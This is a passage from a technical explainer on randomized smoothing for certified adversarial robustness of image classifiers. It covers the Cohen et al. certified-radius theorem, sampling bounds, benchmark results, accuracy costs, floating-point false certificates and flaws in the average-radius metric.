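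A kink is much easier to smooth than a jump. If a convex function has Lipschitz constant G and the noise never moves the input by more than r, the average is at most Gr above the original. For the absolute value with noise spread evenly between −r and r, the average at zero is r/2. *User-level Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2023) states the general result, although it prints the inequality backwards, with the average below the original. It also notes that averaging the derivatives gives the correct slope. Neither result holds for the one-branch program. Its average is wrong by about one half just above the threshold for any r, and its derivatives are all zero. *Gradient-Free Methods for Non-Smooth Convex Stochastic Optimization with Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2023) estimates the slope from function values alone, as the noise-weighted estimator does, but draws its test points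 from the surface of a sphere.

Optimizers also smooth functions that have neither jumps nor kinks, to remove small dips that could trap a search. Starnes and Webster (2023), in *Improved Performance of Stochastic Gradients with Gaussian Smoothing*, give the example (x⁴ − 2x²)/2 + sin(8x), which has many local minima but becomes convex when smoothed with Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.6. They apply smoothing to training neural networks, and derive formulas for the smoothed networks to avoid sampling.

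All of this work uses noise to help a search find a low value of a function, whereas Cohen and colleagues use it to certify the answers of a finished classifier. Suh and colleagues and Onoda and colleagues use the term "randomized smoothing" in its older sense, so their smoothing of a robot's controller doesn't guarantee anything about how the controller will respond to a disturbance.

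## How a smoothed classifier is certified

Randomized smoothing in the later sense does come with a guarantee. Suppose that, on noisy copies of an input x, the base classifier returns its most frequent class with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed classifier returns the same class for every input whose distance from x is less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

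This R is the certified radius. The theorem holds for any base classifier, including a neural network of any design or a program with many branches. It also holds if pA is only a lower bound on the top class's probability and pB is only an upper bound on the probability of every other class, so bounds estimated from random samples are enough.

### The worst possible base classifier

With two classes, pB = 1 − pA. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). For pA = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

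To prove the two-class case, suppose an attacker moves the input from x to x + δ. Let d be the length of δ and A the winning class. The base classifier returns A on some region of the input space, and we know only that this region holds a share pA of the bell curve centred on x. We need the smallest share of the bell curve centred on x + δ that such a region could hold.

For two Gaussians with the same σ, the ratio of the moved curve's density to the original's at a point z is an exponential function of δ·z, so it rises in the direction of the attack and stays constant at right angles to it. Among regions with the same original share, the one that loses the most from the move therefore consists of the points with the lowest ratios. These are the points furthest in the direction opposite the attack, and they form a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. Any other region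 with the same original share replaces part of this half-space with points beyond the boundary, where the ratio is higher, so it keeps more of the moved curve. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to tell which of two distributions a sample came from.

For the half-space to hold a share pA, its boundary has to lie a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) ahead of x. Moving the input forward by d brings it that much closer to the boundary, and the share falls to

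Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ).

Class A keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which means as long as d < σΦ⁻¹(pA). (The lemma that Φ⁻¹(g) has Lipschitz constant 1/σ gives the same radius.)

A half-space classifier generalizes the one-branch program `if x > a then 1 else 0` to more dimensions. Smoothing this program gives class 1 a share of Φ((x − a)/σ), so the certified radius is σ·(x − a)/σ = x − a, the exact distance to the threshold. With a = 2 and x = 3, the share is 0.977 at σ = 0.5 and 0.631 at σ = 3, and the radius is 1 in both cases.

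With more than two classes, the worst case has a second half-space ahead of the input, where the base classifier returns the runner-up. As the input moves forward by d, the runner-up's share rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ) while A's share falls as before, and the two are equal when d = R. A weaker runner-up therefore gives a larger radius. If pA is 0.9 but the other votes are spread over so many classes that pB is 0.02, the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.83 instead of 0.64.

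R is the largest radius that can be proved from pA and pB alone. Cohen and colleagues show that, for any move longer than R, some base classifier has these probabilities but its smoothed version changes its answer. For a particular base classifier, though, the smoothed version's answer can stay the same well beyond R. One example is the base classifier that returns 0 between −0.6 and 0.6 and 1 everywhere else, with σ = 1. At x = 0, class 1 gets 54.9 percent of the vote, which certifies a radius of only 0.12. But class 1 gets a larger share at every other x, so the smoothed classifier returns 1 everywhere and no attack can change its answer.

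### The two earlier guarantees

The earlier guarantees of Lecuyer and colleagues and of Li and colleagues have the same form but smaller radii. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the change from x to x + δ like a change to one person's record in a database, so differential privacy limits how much the probability of each answer can change. Li and colleagues used the Rényi divergence to measure the difference between the distributions of noisy inputs around x and x + δ. Applying the classifier to both distributions can't increase the divergence, so the most probable answer stays the same if the divergence is smaller than the minimum needed to change it.

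Both arguments use general inequalities, so they certify smaller radii than the one derived from the half-space, which is the actual worst case. The table gives the radii from the three formulas for two classes, in units of σ.

| pA | Lecuyer and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Half-space argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 1.03 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.55 | 1.91 | 2.33 |

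The privacy-based radius never exceeds 0.57σ, even for a unanimous vote, because the inequality behind it holds only up to a fixed privacy level. (The figures for Li and colleagues use an exponent of 1/(1 − α), whereas Cohen and colleagues print 1 − α.) The half-space formula is still the standard, and *Position* (2025), a critique of certified defences, describes this worst-case approach as the best performing of the three.

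### From votes to a radius

The certification procedure of Cohen and colleagues has four steps:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of x and note the most common class.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the class's true share, with an error rate of 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σ times Φ⁻¹ of the bound. Otherwise abstain.

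The first two steps use separate samples because the class with the most votes in a sample may lead partly by chance, and estimating its share from the same votes would then overstate it. If the class chosen from the small sample is wrong, its share of the large sample will normally be below one half, and the procedure will abstain. A wrong guess therefore wastes computing time but doesn't increase the risk of a false certificate.

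The bound in step 3 is the Clopper–Pearson bound, the share at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have a probability of exactly 0.001. Whatever the true share is, the bound exceeds it in at most one run in a thousand. For the runner-up, the procedure uses 1 minus the bound, as if all the other votes went to a single class. Cohen and colleagues found that this was usually close to the truth. The procedure has changed little since. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which protects the digital fingerprints used to recognise copies of an image, uses the same steps and bound.

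If σ = 0.5 and 90,000 of the 100,000 votes agree, the bound is 0.897 and the radius is 0.63, slightly below the 0.64 for an exact share of 0.9. If instead 90 out of 100 votes agree, the bound falls to 0.775 and the radius to 0.38. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) estimates this loss of radius by treating the vote share as normally distributed. Under that approximation, the loss is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so a hundred times as many samples reduce it to about a tenth.

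The number of samples limits the radius even when the vote is unanimous. If the true share is p, n votes all agree with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.001 gives a lower bound on p of 0.001^(1/n), which is 0.99993 for 100,000 votes. With that many votes, the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ, even if the base classifier returns the same class for every possible input.

| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on the share | Largest radius |
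|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 samples, although Cohen and colleagues give roughly 100,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of samples adds less to the radius than the one before. A larger σ raises the limit on the radius but also makes the images harder to classify.

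Certifying one photograph this way took 110 seconds. Returning a class without a radius takes much less computation, because the vote only has to determine which class leads. With 100 samples, this took 0.15 seconds and the procedure abstained on 12 percent of images, a rate that fell to 1 percent with 10,000 samples.

The certificate applies to the exact smoothed classifier, not to a small sample of its votes. Within the certified radius, an attacker can't make another class win, but may be able to make the probabilities of the top two classes so close that a sampled vote can't separate them, and the classifier would then often abstain. If this is a concern, Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the winner keeps a clear lead.

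Another objection is that the guarantee is only probabilistic, because the error rate can never reach zero. *LipNeXt* (2026), which builds large networks with Lipschitz constants known by design, argues that even an error rate below 0.1 percent is unacceptable where security is critical, and that lowering it takes far more samples. The increase is smaller than this suggests, because the number of unanimous votes needed for a given radius is proportional to the logarithm of 1 divided by the error rate. Going from one error in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of votes.

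### Why sampling is enough for votes

The argument against sampling was that it can miss rare executions that dominate a program's average. A classifier's votes are each 0 or 1, so rare votes cannot dominate the average vote.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n independent samples between 0 and 1 exceeds the true average by more than √(ln(1/α)/(2n)) with probability at most α. With 100,000 samples and α = 0.001, this margin is about 0.006. It doesn't depend on the number of pixels, the size of the network or the number of paths through a program. So 100,000 runs of the gearbox program, which has 2²⁰⁰ paths, would estimate its average output just as accurately if it returned only 0 or 1.

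If the outputs span a range of M, the margin is M times as large as for a range of 1. For the program that returns 10,000,000 when x > 5 and 0 otherwise, the margin is about 59,000, although the average at x = 0 with σ = 1 is 2.9. Reducing the margin to 1 would take about 350 trillion runs. If the outputs have no known limit, the inequality gives no margin, because an unsampled execution could add any amount to the average.

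Base classifiers that return scores instead of votes need bounds too. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses the Clopper–Pearson bound for votes and inequalities such as Hoeffding's for scores. Bernstein's inequality gives a tighter bound when the scores vary little between noisy copies.

Certification also leaves less to estimate from samples than tuning does. Tuning requires an estimate of every parameter's effect, so the noise-weighted estimator needs more runs as the number of parameters grows. In certification, an attacker can change a photograph's colour values in any combination, but the half-space argument already gives the worst direction, so the samples are needed only to estimate the winning class's share.

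Rare events still matter when the share is close to 1, because a tiny change in the share then changes the radius a lot. Suppose the classifier is `if x > 5 then 1 else 0`, with x = 0 and σ = 1. The nearest input with a different answer is 5 away. There is a 97 percent chance that all 100,000 votes will be 0, in which case the samples have missed the rare executions here too, and the certified radius is 3.8. Unlike an ordinary sample average, the confidence bound allows for the possibility that up to 0.007 percent of votes would go the other way, so the certified radius is valid but smaller than it could be.

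### Certified accuracy since 2019

The usual measure of a certified classifier is its certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. The main tests use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In 2019, randomized smoothing was the only certified defence that had worked on full-size ImageNet pictures.

Cohen and colleagues certified 49 percent of a sample of 500 images at radius 0.5, 37 percent at 1.0, 19 percent at 2.0 and 12 percent at 3.0. Guessing would be right 0.1 percent of the time. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a change of length 1.0 could take one value from black to full brightness, or change 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255. (Their summary lists σ = 0.5 for the result at radius 2.0. That is impossible, because 100,000 votes can't certify more than 1.9 at that noise level. Their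 detailed results show that the 19 percent came from σ = 1.)

These percentages are estimates because each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction that would lower 49 percent to about 48 percent, at a confidence level of 99.9 percent. The choice of 500 images adds more uncertainty, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

The certified radius doesn't depend directly on the number of pixels, but a larger picture can be classified under more noise. Averaging each two-by-two block of pixels halves the noise, so if the resolution doubles in each direction, σ and the certified radius can double too. Enlarging a picture this way also doubles the length of a visible change, so a radius of 0.5 covers less in the larger picture, while a doubled radius covers the same visible changes as before.

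Later in 2019, Salman and colleagues raised certified accuracy from 49 to 56 percent at radius 0.5, and from 19 to 28 percent at radius 2.0. They kept the same certification procedure but trained the base classifier against attacks on its smoothed version. For each training image, they searched for a nearby image that lowered the correct class's average score under noise, then trained on noisy copies of it. The search needed the slope of the average score, which they mostly estimated from the network's derivatives. They also tried the noise-weighted estimator, but it produced weak attacks, and they suspected that its variance was too high. The estimator's variance formula would predict high variance here, because an image has one coordinate for every colour value.

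These base classifiers were all trained on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean images usually fails on noisy ones. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), a network trained on clean ImageNet images had a certified accuracy of 0.4 percent at radius 0 with σ = 0.5, compared with 56.5 percent for one trained with noise.

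A denoiser can also clean each noisy copy before the classifier votes on it. The denoiser and the classifier together form another base classifier, so the theorem applies unchanged. People can therefore use a strong classifier that someone else trained on clean images.

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models are trained to predict the noise in pictures at different noise levels, and they generate pictures by removing noise in many small steps. Carlini and colleagues chose the step whose noise level matched σ, rescaled the noisy picture to suit the model, and subtracted all the predicted noise at once. Removing the noise step by step would be slower and would let errors build up.

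Any error in the predicted noise stays in the picture, however, so the classifier sees pictures unlike the ones it learned from. Carlini and colleagues reduced this problem by fine-tuning the classifier on denoised pictures. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues adjusted random noise to increase the classifier's error, then fine-tuned the classifier on the denoised results. The table compares their ImageNet results with those from 2019.

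| Radius | Training with noise (2019) | Denoising, ordinary fine-tuning | Denoising, fine-tuning on difficult noise (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 68% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 59% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 39% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 22% | 29% |

Denoising alone doesn't explain the gap between the first column and the others, because the newer systems also use a much stronger classifier. The difference between the last two columns is less certain, because Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 images, which gives each of their percentages a standard error of 4 or 5 points. Their 29 percent at radius 3.0 is still a demanding result, because with 10,000 votes per image and noise levels up to σ = 1, at least 9,997 votes had to agree for each image certified at that radius.

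Denoising can do better at one radius and worse at another. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the 2025 method certified 46.6 percent of the pictures at radius 1.0, compared with 39.6 percent for the method of Salman and colleagues. At radius 0.25, it certified 69.6 percent, compared with their 74.9 percent.

According to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), extra denoising steps add randomness of their own, which makes the votes less consistent. Taking five votes instead of one reduced this problem and raised certified accuracy, but lowered accuracy on clean images.

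### Tighter and cheaper certificates

R is the largest radius that can be certified from pA and pB alone, so certifying a larger radius requires either better estimates of these two numbers or more information about the base classifier.

Estimating the runner-up's share separately can improve the certificate. Suppose the leading class has 40 percent of the vote and the runner-up 20 percent. The standard procedure abstains because the leader has no majority, but the full formula gives a radius of 0.15 at σ = 0.5. However, the runner-up isn't known in advance, and bounding all 1,000 ImageNet classes at once means dividing the permitted error rate by 1,000, which makes every bound looser. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* uses the small first sample to sort the classes into groups: the leader, the runner-up, perhaps a few other strong classes, and all the rest together.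 It usually needs only three to five groups, so it divides the error rate by that number instead. This takes no extra runs of the network. The paper also shows that some earlier work divided the error rate by only two, which can break the guarantee.

The same paper derives a larger radius for base classifiers with a known Lipschitz constant, but for ordinary networks the constant is only an estimate. For one network trained with noise of σ = 0.5, a search near the test images found a steepest slope of 19, while multiplying the layers' constants gave a provable bound of about 10 billion. A search can miss the steepest point, so a radius based on the estimate isn't a certificate. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* uses the estimated radius to help explain why smoothed classifiers often withstand attacks well beyond their certified radius.

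*Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterpart of the theorem for encoders, networks that don't choose between classes but turn a picture into a list of numbers, its features, for other systems to use. The paper compares two pictures' features by their cosine similarity, rescaled from the range −1 to 1 to a score between 0 and 1. The lemma about Φ⁻¹ then applies to S, the average score between the clean picture and its noisy copies. For every picture within a distance σ(Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹(0.75)) of the clean one, the smoothed encoder's output has a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the clean picture's features. With S = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, this distance is 0.30.

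Sampling remains slow. Lin and colleagues measured about two minutes to collect 100,000 votes for one ImageNet picture, even on a recent graphics processor. A 2024 method by Václav Voráček saves time by stopping as soon as the votes are conclusive, using confidence bounds that stay valid while the votes come in. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, it cut the time from 124 to 25 seconds with almost no loss of certified accuracy.

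Lin and colleagues propose a more drastic shortcut, which took 11 seconds. They approximate the network near x by a linear function, estimate how noise would affect its scores, and draw the votes from a simple probability distribution fitted to the result. Their own figures cast doubt on their description of the resulting radii as certified. On CIFAR-10, with a network trained only on clean images, the shortcut gives a certified accuracy of 85.4 percent at radius 0, while real votes give 8.4 percent. Certified accuracy at radius 0 is the share of inputs on which the smoothed classifier is right and the procedure doesn't abstain, so the shortcut's figure can't be for the classifier that the real votes define. The shortcut's confidence bound covers the error from sampling the simple distribution but not the error from replacing the network with it.

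## What smoothing costs a classifier

A certified radius guarantees that the classifier gives the same answer for every input within that radius, but the answer may be wrong. More noise allows larger radii but causes more errors, which affect some classes more than others. The guarantee is also weak against small changes to every pixel, slow to compute, and based on exact arithmetic, which computers only approximate.

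### Accuracy

On ImageNet, the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues got 67 percent of pictures right at σ = 0.25, 57 percent at 0.5 and 44 percent at 1.0. Keeping σ low has its own price, because with 100,000 votes the certified radius can't exceed 3.8σ. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, list the certified accuracy at each noise level:

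| σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

The figures usually quoted for the method, 49 percent at radius 0.5 and 12 percent at radius 3.0, therefore belong to different classifiers. The classifier that reaches 12 percent at radius 3.0 reaches only 38 percent at radius 0.5.

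Averaging doesn't have to reduce accuracy. It leaves every output of the one-branch classifier unchanged. With two classes, if the base classifier is right on 51 percent of the noisy copies of every picture, the smoothed classifier is always right. Accuracy falls because noise hides the details that distinguish the classes and produces pictures unlike those an ordinary network was trained on. In 150,528 dimensions, noise with σ = 0.5 moves a picture about σ√d = 194, half the distance between an all-black picture and an all-white one.

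Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, measured the accuracy by class of smoothed networks trained only on clean pictures. On ImageNet, accuracy for the median class fell from 78 percent without noise to 10 percent at σ = 0.25 and 0 at σ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, accuracy was 98 percent for one class and 0 for more than three-quarters of the classes, so the smoothed classifier evidently gave almost every picture the same label.

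Training on noisy pictures or adding a denoiser recovers much of this loss, though no remedy can restore details that the noise has destroyed. Fu and Wang (2024), in *Certified PEFTSmoothing*, freeze an existing network and train a small number of added parameters on noisy pictures. On ImageNet, they report results comparable to those with a diffusion denoiser while training about a thousandth as many parameters.

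### Narrow and enclosed regions

Suppose a base classifier returns class 1 for inputs between −1 and 1 and class 0 for all others. At x = 1, half of the noisy copies fall above 1 and a few fall below −1, so class 1 gets less than half of the vote. Smoothing therefore shrinks the class 1 region at any noise level. With σ = 1 the region runs from −0.93 to 0.93, with σ = 1.4 it runs from about −0.48 to 0.48, and above σ = 1.48 it disappears. The same effect shifts a program's minimum away from a narrow region of low error.

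In higher dimensions, enclosed regions disappear at much lower noise levels. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that any bounded region shrinks and eventually vanishes as σ grows. With two classes, a ball of radius R in d dimensions vanishes at about σ = R/√d, because the noise then carries half of the copies out of the ball even from its center. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so a ball of radius 10 vanishes at σ = 0.18. All possible CIFAR-10 pictures fit inside a ball of radius 27.7, and a class confined to that ball would vanish at about σ = 0.5. (Mohapatra and colleagues give a looser limit of 0.71.)

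Smoothing can also shrink a region that isn't enclosed. If class 1 is the quadrant where x₁ and x₂ are both positive, it gets only a quarter of the vote at the corner, and the boundary moves inward along the diagonal to x₁ = x₂ = 0.54σ. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that cone-shaped regions shrink in the same way, by a distance proportional to σ.

Differences between classes on CIFAR-10 were large, even though these networks were trained on noisy images. A wrong answer counts as 0 in this table's average radius.

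| σ | Accuracy, worst class | Accuracy, best class | Average radius, all pictures | Average radius, correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 68% | 93% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55% | 89% | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 82% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 21% | 73% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 3.0 | 1% | 41% | 0.32 | 1.80 |

At σ = 1, cats did worst, with 22 percent classified correctly in one run, compared with 68 percent of ships. Some of this gap existed without smoothing, since a network trained on clean pictures classified 78 percent of its worst class correctly and 96 percent of its best.

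The theorem about vanishing regions matters less in practice because training with noise extends class regions well beyond the ball that contains all real pictures. If it didn't, classifiers with σ = 1 could not work as well as they do. Training with noise also enlarges the regions of compact classes, which partly offsets the shrinkage from smoothing.

But smoothing can enlarge one class's region at another's expense. In a simplified version of an example from Mohapatra and colleagues, each input is a single number. Half of the training data belongs to class 1 and equals 0. The other half belongs to class 2, with four-fifths of it at −0.01 and one-fifth at 1. Without noise, a classifier can separate all three values. With noise of σ = 0.5, the values 0 and −0.01 become almost indistinguishable, and class 1 is the better guess for both because it is more common there. The smoothed classifier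 then gets all of class 1 right but only a fifth of class 2.

Training on more noisy copies of each picture gave mixed results. At σ = 0.5, using 10 copies instead of one raised the accuracy for the worst CIFAR-10 class from 46 to 51 percent, but using 50 copies lowered it to 0.

### Small changes to every pixel

The certified radius is a straight-line distance, but many attacks can change every colour value at once, each by up to a fixed limit. Changing d values by t each moves the picture a distance of t√d, so a certified radius of 0.5 allows a change of 0.5/√d in every value. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, this is 2.3 steps on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 steps on ImageNet. Stored colour values change in whole steps, so a limit of 0.33 allows no change to an ImageNet picture.

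A certified radius must be at least 1.52 to cover a change of one step in every value of an ImageNet image, and at least 12.2 to cover eight steps. With 100,000 votes, certifying a radius of 12.2 requires a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the highest level that Cohen and colleagues used on ImageNet.

Other kinds of noise don't remove the problem. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) prove a limit for every noise distribution, even one that varies with the input. They assume that some base classifier can distinguish the noisy copies of any two inputs at least 1 apart, with some fixed degree of success. A certificate based only on the vote share then can't allow a change per value larger than a constant divided by √d. Gaussian noise already achieves this limit, up to a constant factor.

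The reason is easiest to see for Gaussian noise. When distance means the largest change in any one value, two pictures that differ by 1 in a single value are 1 apart, so the noise on each value must be small enough to leave that difference detectable. Changing all d values by t is as easy to detect as changing one value by t√d, so t has to shrink as d grows for the change to stay hidden by the noise.

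Yang and colleagues describe two other papers from 2020 with related conclusions. Blum and colleagues showed that any noise that protects against such attacks must be large on each coordinate, and Kumar and colleagues showed that certain families of noise lose protection as the dimension rises.

The accuracy condition that Yang and colleagues call mild is demanding for photographs. A classifier rarely needs to respond to a change in one pixel, and pictures of different classes usually differ in many. Doubling a picture's resolution in each direction allows the noise and the certified radius to double, but √d doubles too, so the permitted change per value stays the same. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the larger noise breaks its accuracy condition. In practice, though, researchers have used similar noise levels on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On ImageNet, even a certified radius of 3.0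 covers a change of only about two steps per value.

Changing the kind of noise does help when the limit is on the sum of all the changes. For a total change of 4.0 on ImageNet, Yang and colleagues certified 25 percent of pictures with uniform noise, while earlier work certified 14 percent with Laplace noise.

Another way around the limit is to measure more than the vote share. Because the smoothed average is analytic, its value and all its derivatives at one input determine it everywhere. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, point out that a certificate using all this information could be exact, so the impossibility results don't apply to it.

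The practical method uses only the vote share and its slope, but it can help a lot in favorable cases. For the classifier that returns 0 between −0.6 and 0.6 and 1 everywhere else, the vote share alone certifies a radius of only 0.12 at x = 0 with σ = 1. Knowing that the slope there is zero raises the radius to about 0.47. On real pictures, the improvement in straight-line radius was small, but the method did better against attacks confined to one colour channel or limited by the sum of the changes.

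### The cost of 100,100 runs

The standard method for certifying a smoothed classifier's prediction runs the classifier 100,100 times per picture, compared with once for an unsmoothed prediction. This takes 110 seconds for an ImageNet picture, so certifying the 500 test pictures that Cohen and colleagues used takes about 15 hours.

Stopping the vote early, as in Voráček's 2024 method, saves time without weakening the guarantee. Faster methods have tended to weaken it. *Accelerated Smoothing* (Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta, 2024) trains a second network to predict how the votes would split, then uses the predicted counts in the usual confidence formula. This was about 600 times faster on CIFAR-10, but the predicted radius was larger than the sampled one for 19 to 23 percent of test pictures. The formula accounts for chance in sampling the votes but not for errors in the network's predictions,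 so these radii are estimates, not certificates. Collecting the votes to train the second network also took 180 to 190 hours, enough time to certify about 58,000 pictures the usual way.

Lin and colleagues' shortcut ran up to 494 times faster than sampling on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4, but it replaces real votes with an approximation. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes substitutes that need less computation and come with what it calls marginal guarantees. In statistics, a marginal guarantee holds on average over inputs, not for each input.

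### False certificates

Even with exact arithmetic, each certificate has up to a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong. Across 500 pictures, the chance of at least one false certificate can reach 39 percent. More votes can reduce this chance, but they don't protect against rounding errors.

The theorem assumes exact real numbers, whereas computers round the result of every addition. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) builds a classifier that exploits this rounding. The classifier subtracts a fixed number *a* from its input, adds *a* back, and returns 1 if the result equals the input and 0 otherwise. With exact arithmetic, it would always return 1.

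A calculator that keeps three significant digits illustrates the problem. Let a = 0.824 and let the noise be 0.0123. If the original input is 0, the noisy input is 0.0123. Subtracting a gives −0.8117, which rounds to −0.812, and adding a back gives 0.012. This differs from the noisy input, so the classifier returns 0. If the original input is a, the noisy input is 0.8363, which rounds to 0.836 before the classifier receives it. Subtracting a and adding it back gives 0.836 again, so the classifier returns 1.

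Voráček and Hein ran this classifier with a = 210/255 and σ = 0.5. It returned 1 on all 100,000 noisy copies of a, which certifies a radius of 1.9 with the usual confidence bound. But it returned 1 on only 46 percent of the noisy copies of the input 0, so the smoothed classifier returns 0 there. The certificate is false because the two inputs are 0.82 apart, which is within the certified radius.

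The same trick works on pictures. A classifier built this way for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, sorted into two groups, has 100 percent certified accuracy at radius 3, although each picture has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company could use such a classifier on a leaked test set and an ordinary network on everything else.

Their repair generates the noisy pictures directly as whole-number colour values. It calculates the probability of each value with high-precision arithmetic, then uses random integers to choose among them. In effect, rounding the noisy picture becomes the first step of the base classifier. The theorem allows any base classifier, so the guarantee holds again. In the example with a = 210/255, the repaired procedure certifies a radius of only 0.6.

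The repair adds almost no computing time if all pictures share the same set of random noise. With 10,000 votes, an ImageNet certificate took 8.67 seconds instead of 8.65, while drawing fresh noise for each picture took 129 seconds. Sharing noise doesn't change each certificate's error rate, but failures on different pictures are no longer independent.

Voráček and Hein found almost no difference between the results of the standard and repaired procedures for ordinary networks. At σ = 0.5 and radius 0.5, both gave a certified accuracy of 50.2 percent on 500 CIFAR-10 images. The false certificates came from classifiers designed to produce them. This suggests that published results are about right, but only the repaired procedure rules out such false certificates.

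### The trouble with average radius

Many papers summarise a smoothed classifier by its average certified radius, counting wrong answers as 0. Sun and colleagues show that this can reward a useless classifier. Suppose a test set has two equally common classes and σ = 1. One classifier always gives the same answer, so it gets half of the inputs right, with unanimous votes. Another is right on 90 percent of the noisy copies of every input, so its smoothed version is always right. Their average radii depend on the number of votes:

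| Votes per input | Always the same answer | Right on 90% of noisy copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

A training method can raise the average radius by working on easy pictures and neglecting hard ones, because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1. Raising a picture's vote share from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.76σ to its radius, as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.78. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 adds nothing.

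Sun and colleagues did this deliberately to test it. Partway through training, they discarded the pictures the network usually got wrong under noise, then gave extra weight to the easiest of the rest. They also looked for noise that could still fool the network on easy pictures. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, this raised the average radius from 0.562 with ordinary noise training to 0.760, slightly above the previous best of 0.757. Accuracy at radius 0 fell from 68.7 to 59.3 percent, while certified accuracy at radius 1.5 rose from 9.4 to 29.0 percent.

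Established training methods show a milder version of the same pattern. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, Salman and colleagues' adversarial training raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 37 to 43 percent but lowered accuracy at radius 0 from 57 to 54 percent. Sun and colleagues accept that the gains at large radii are real progress, but they object to treating a higher average certified radius as an overall improvement. They found ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that modified the base classifier and claimed the best results so far. Seven of these based the claim on average certified radius without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

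They recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, with σ chosen separately for each radius, along with the full distribution of vote shares. The best accuracies show what the method can achieve at each radius, but no single classifier achieves them all. The distribution of vote shares describes a single classifier and shows how many pictures it fails on.

Neither measure shows which classes those pictures belong to, so accuracy also has to be reported separately for each class. In the CIFAR-10 results of Mohapatra and colleagues, raising σ from 0.5 to 1.0 barely changed the average radius but halved the accuracy for the worst class.

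## When the smoothed version of a branching system can be put to use

An engineer who tunes a thermostat by smoothing uses the smoothed program only during the search, then installs the original. With a classifier, the smoothed version itself goes into service. Other branching programs could also run on noisy copies of their inputs, but only under certain conditions. Their outputs must be combined in a sensible way, such as by a vote, an average or a median. An average also needs outputs with a known range, because otherwise a rare extreme output can dominate it. The program must still do its job when its inputs are noisy. Most methods also need many runs, which must be fast and free of side effects. Collecting 100 votes on a photograph took 0.15 seconds, which is too slow for a controller that reacts 100 times a second, and running a payment program 100 times could make repeated payments.

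### Ensembles of decision stumps

A decision stump is a one-branch program of the form `if xⱼ > v then r else l`, where xⱼ is one feature of the input and l and r are adjustable outputs between 0 and 1. A stump ensemble averages the outputs of many stumps and returns class 1 if the average is above one half. Tree-based models of this kind are common in medicine and finance, where the data usually come in tables.

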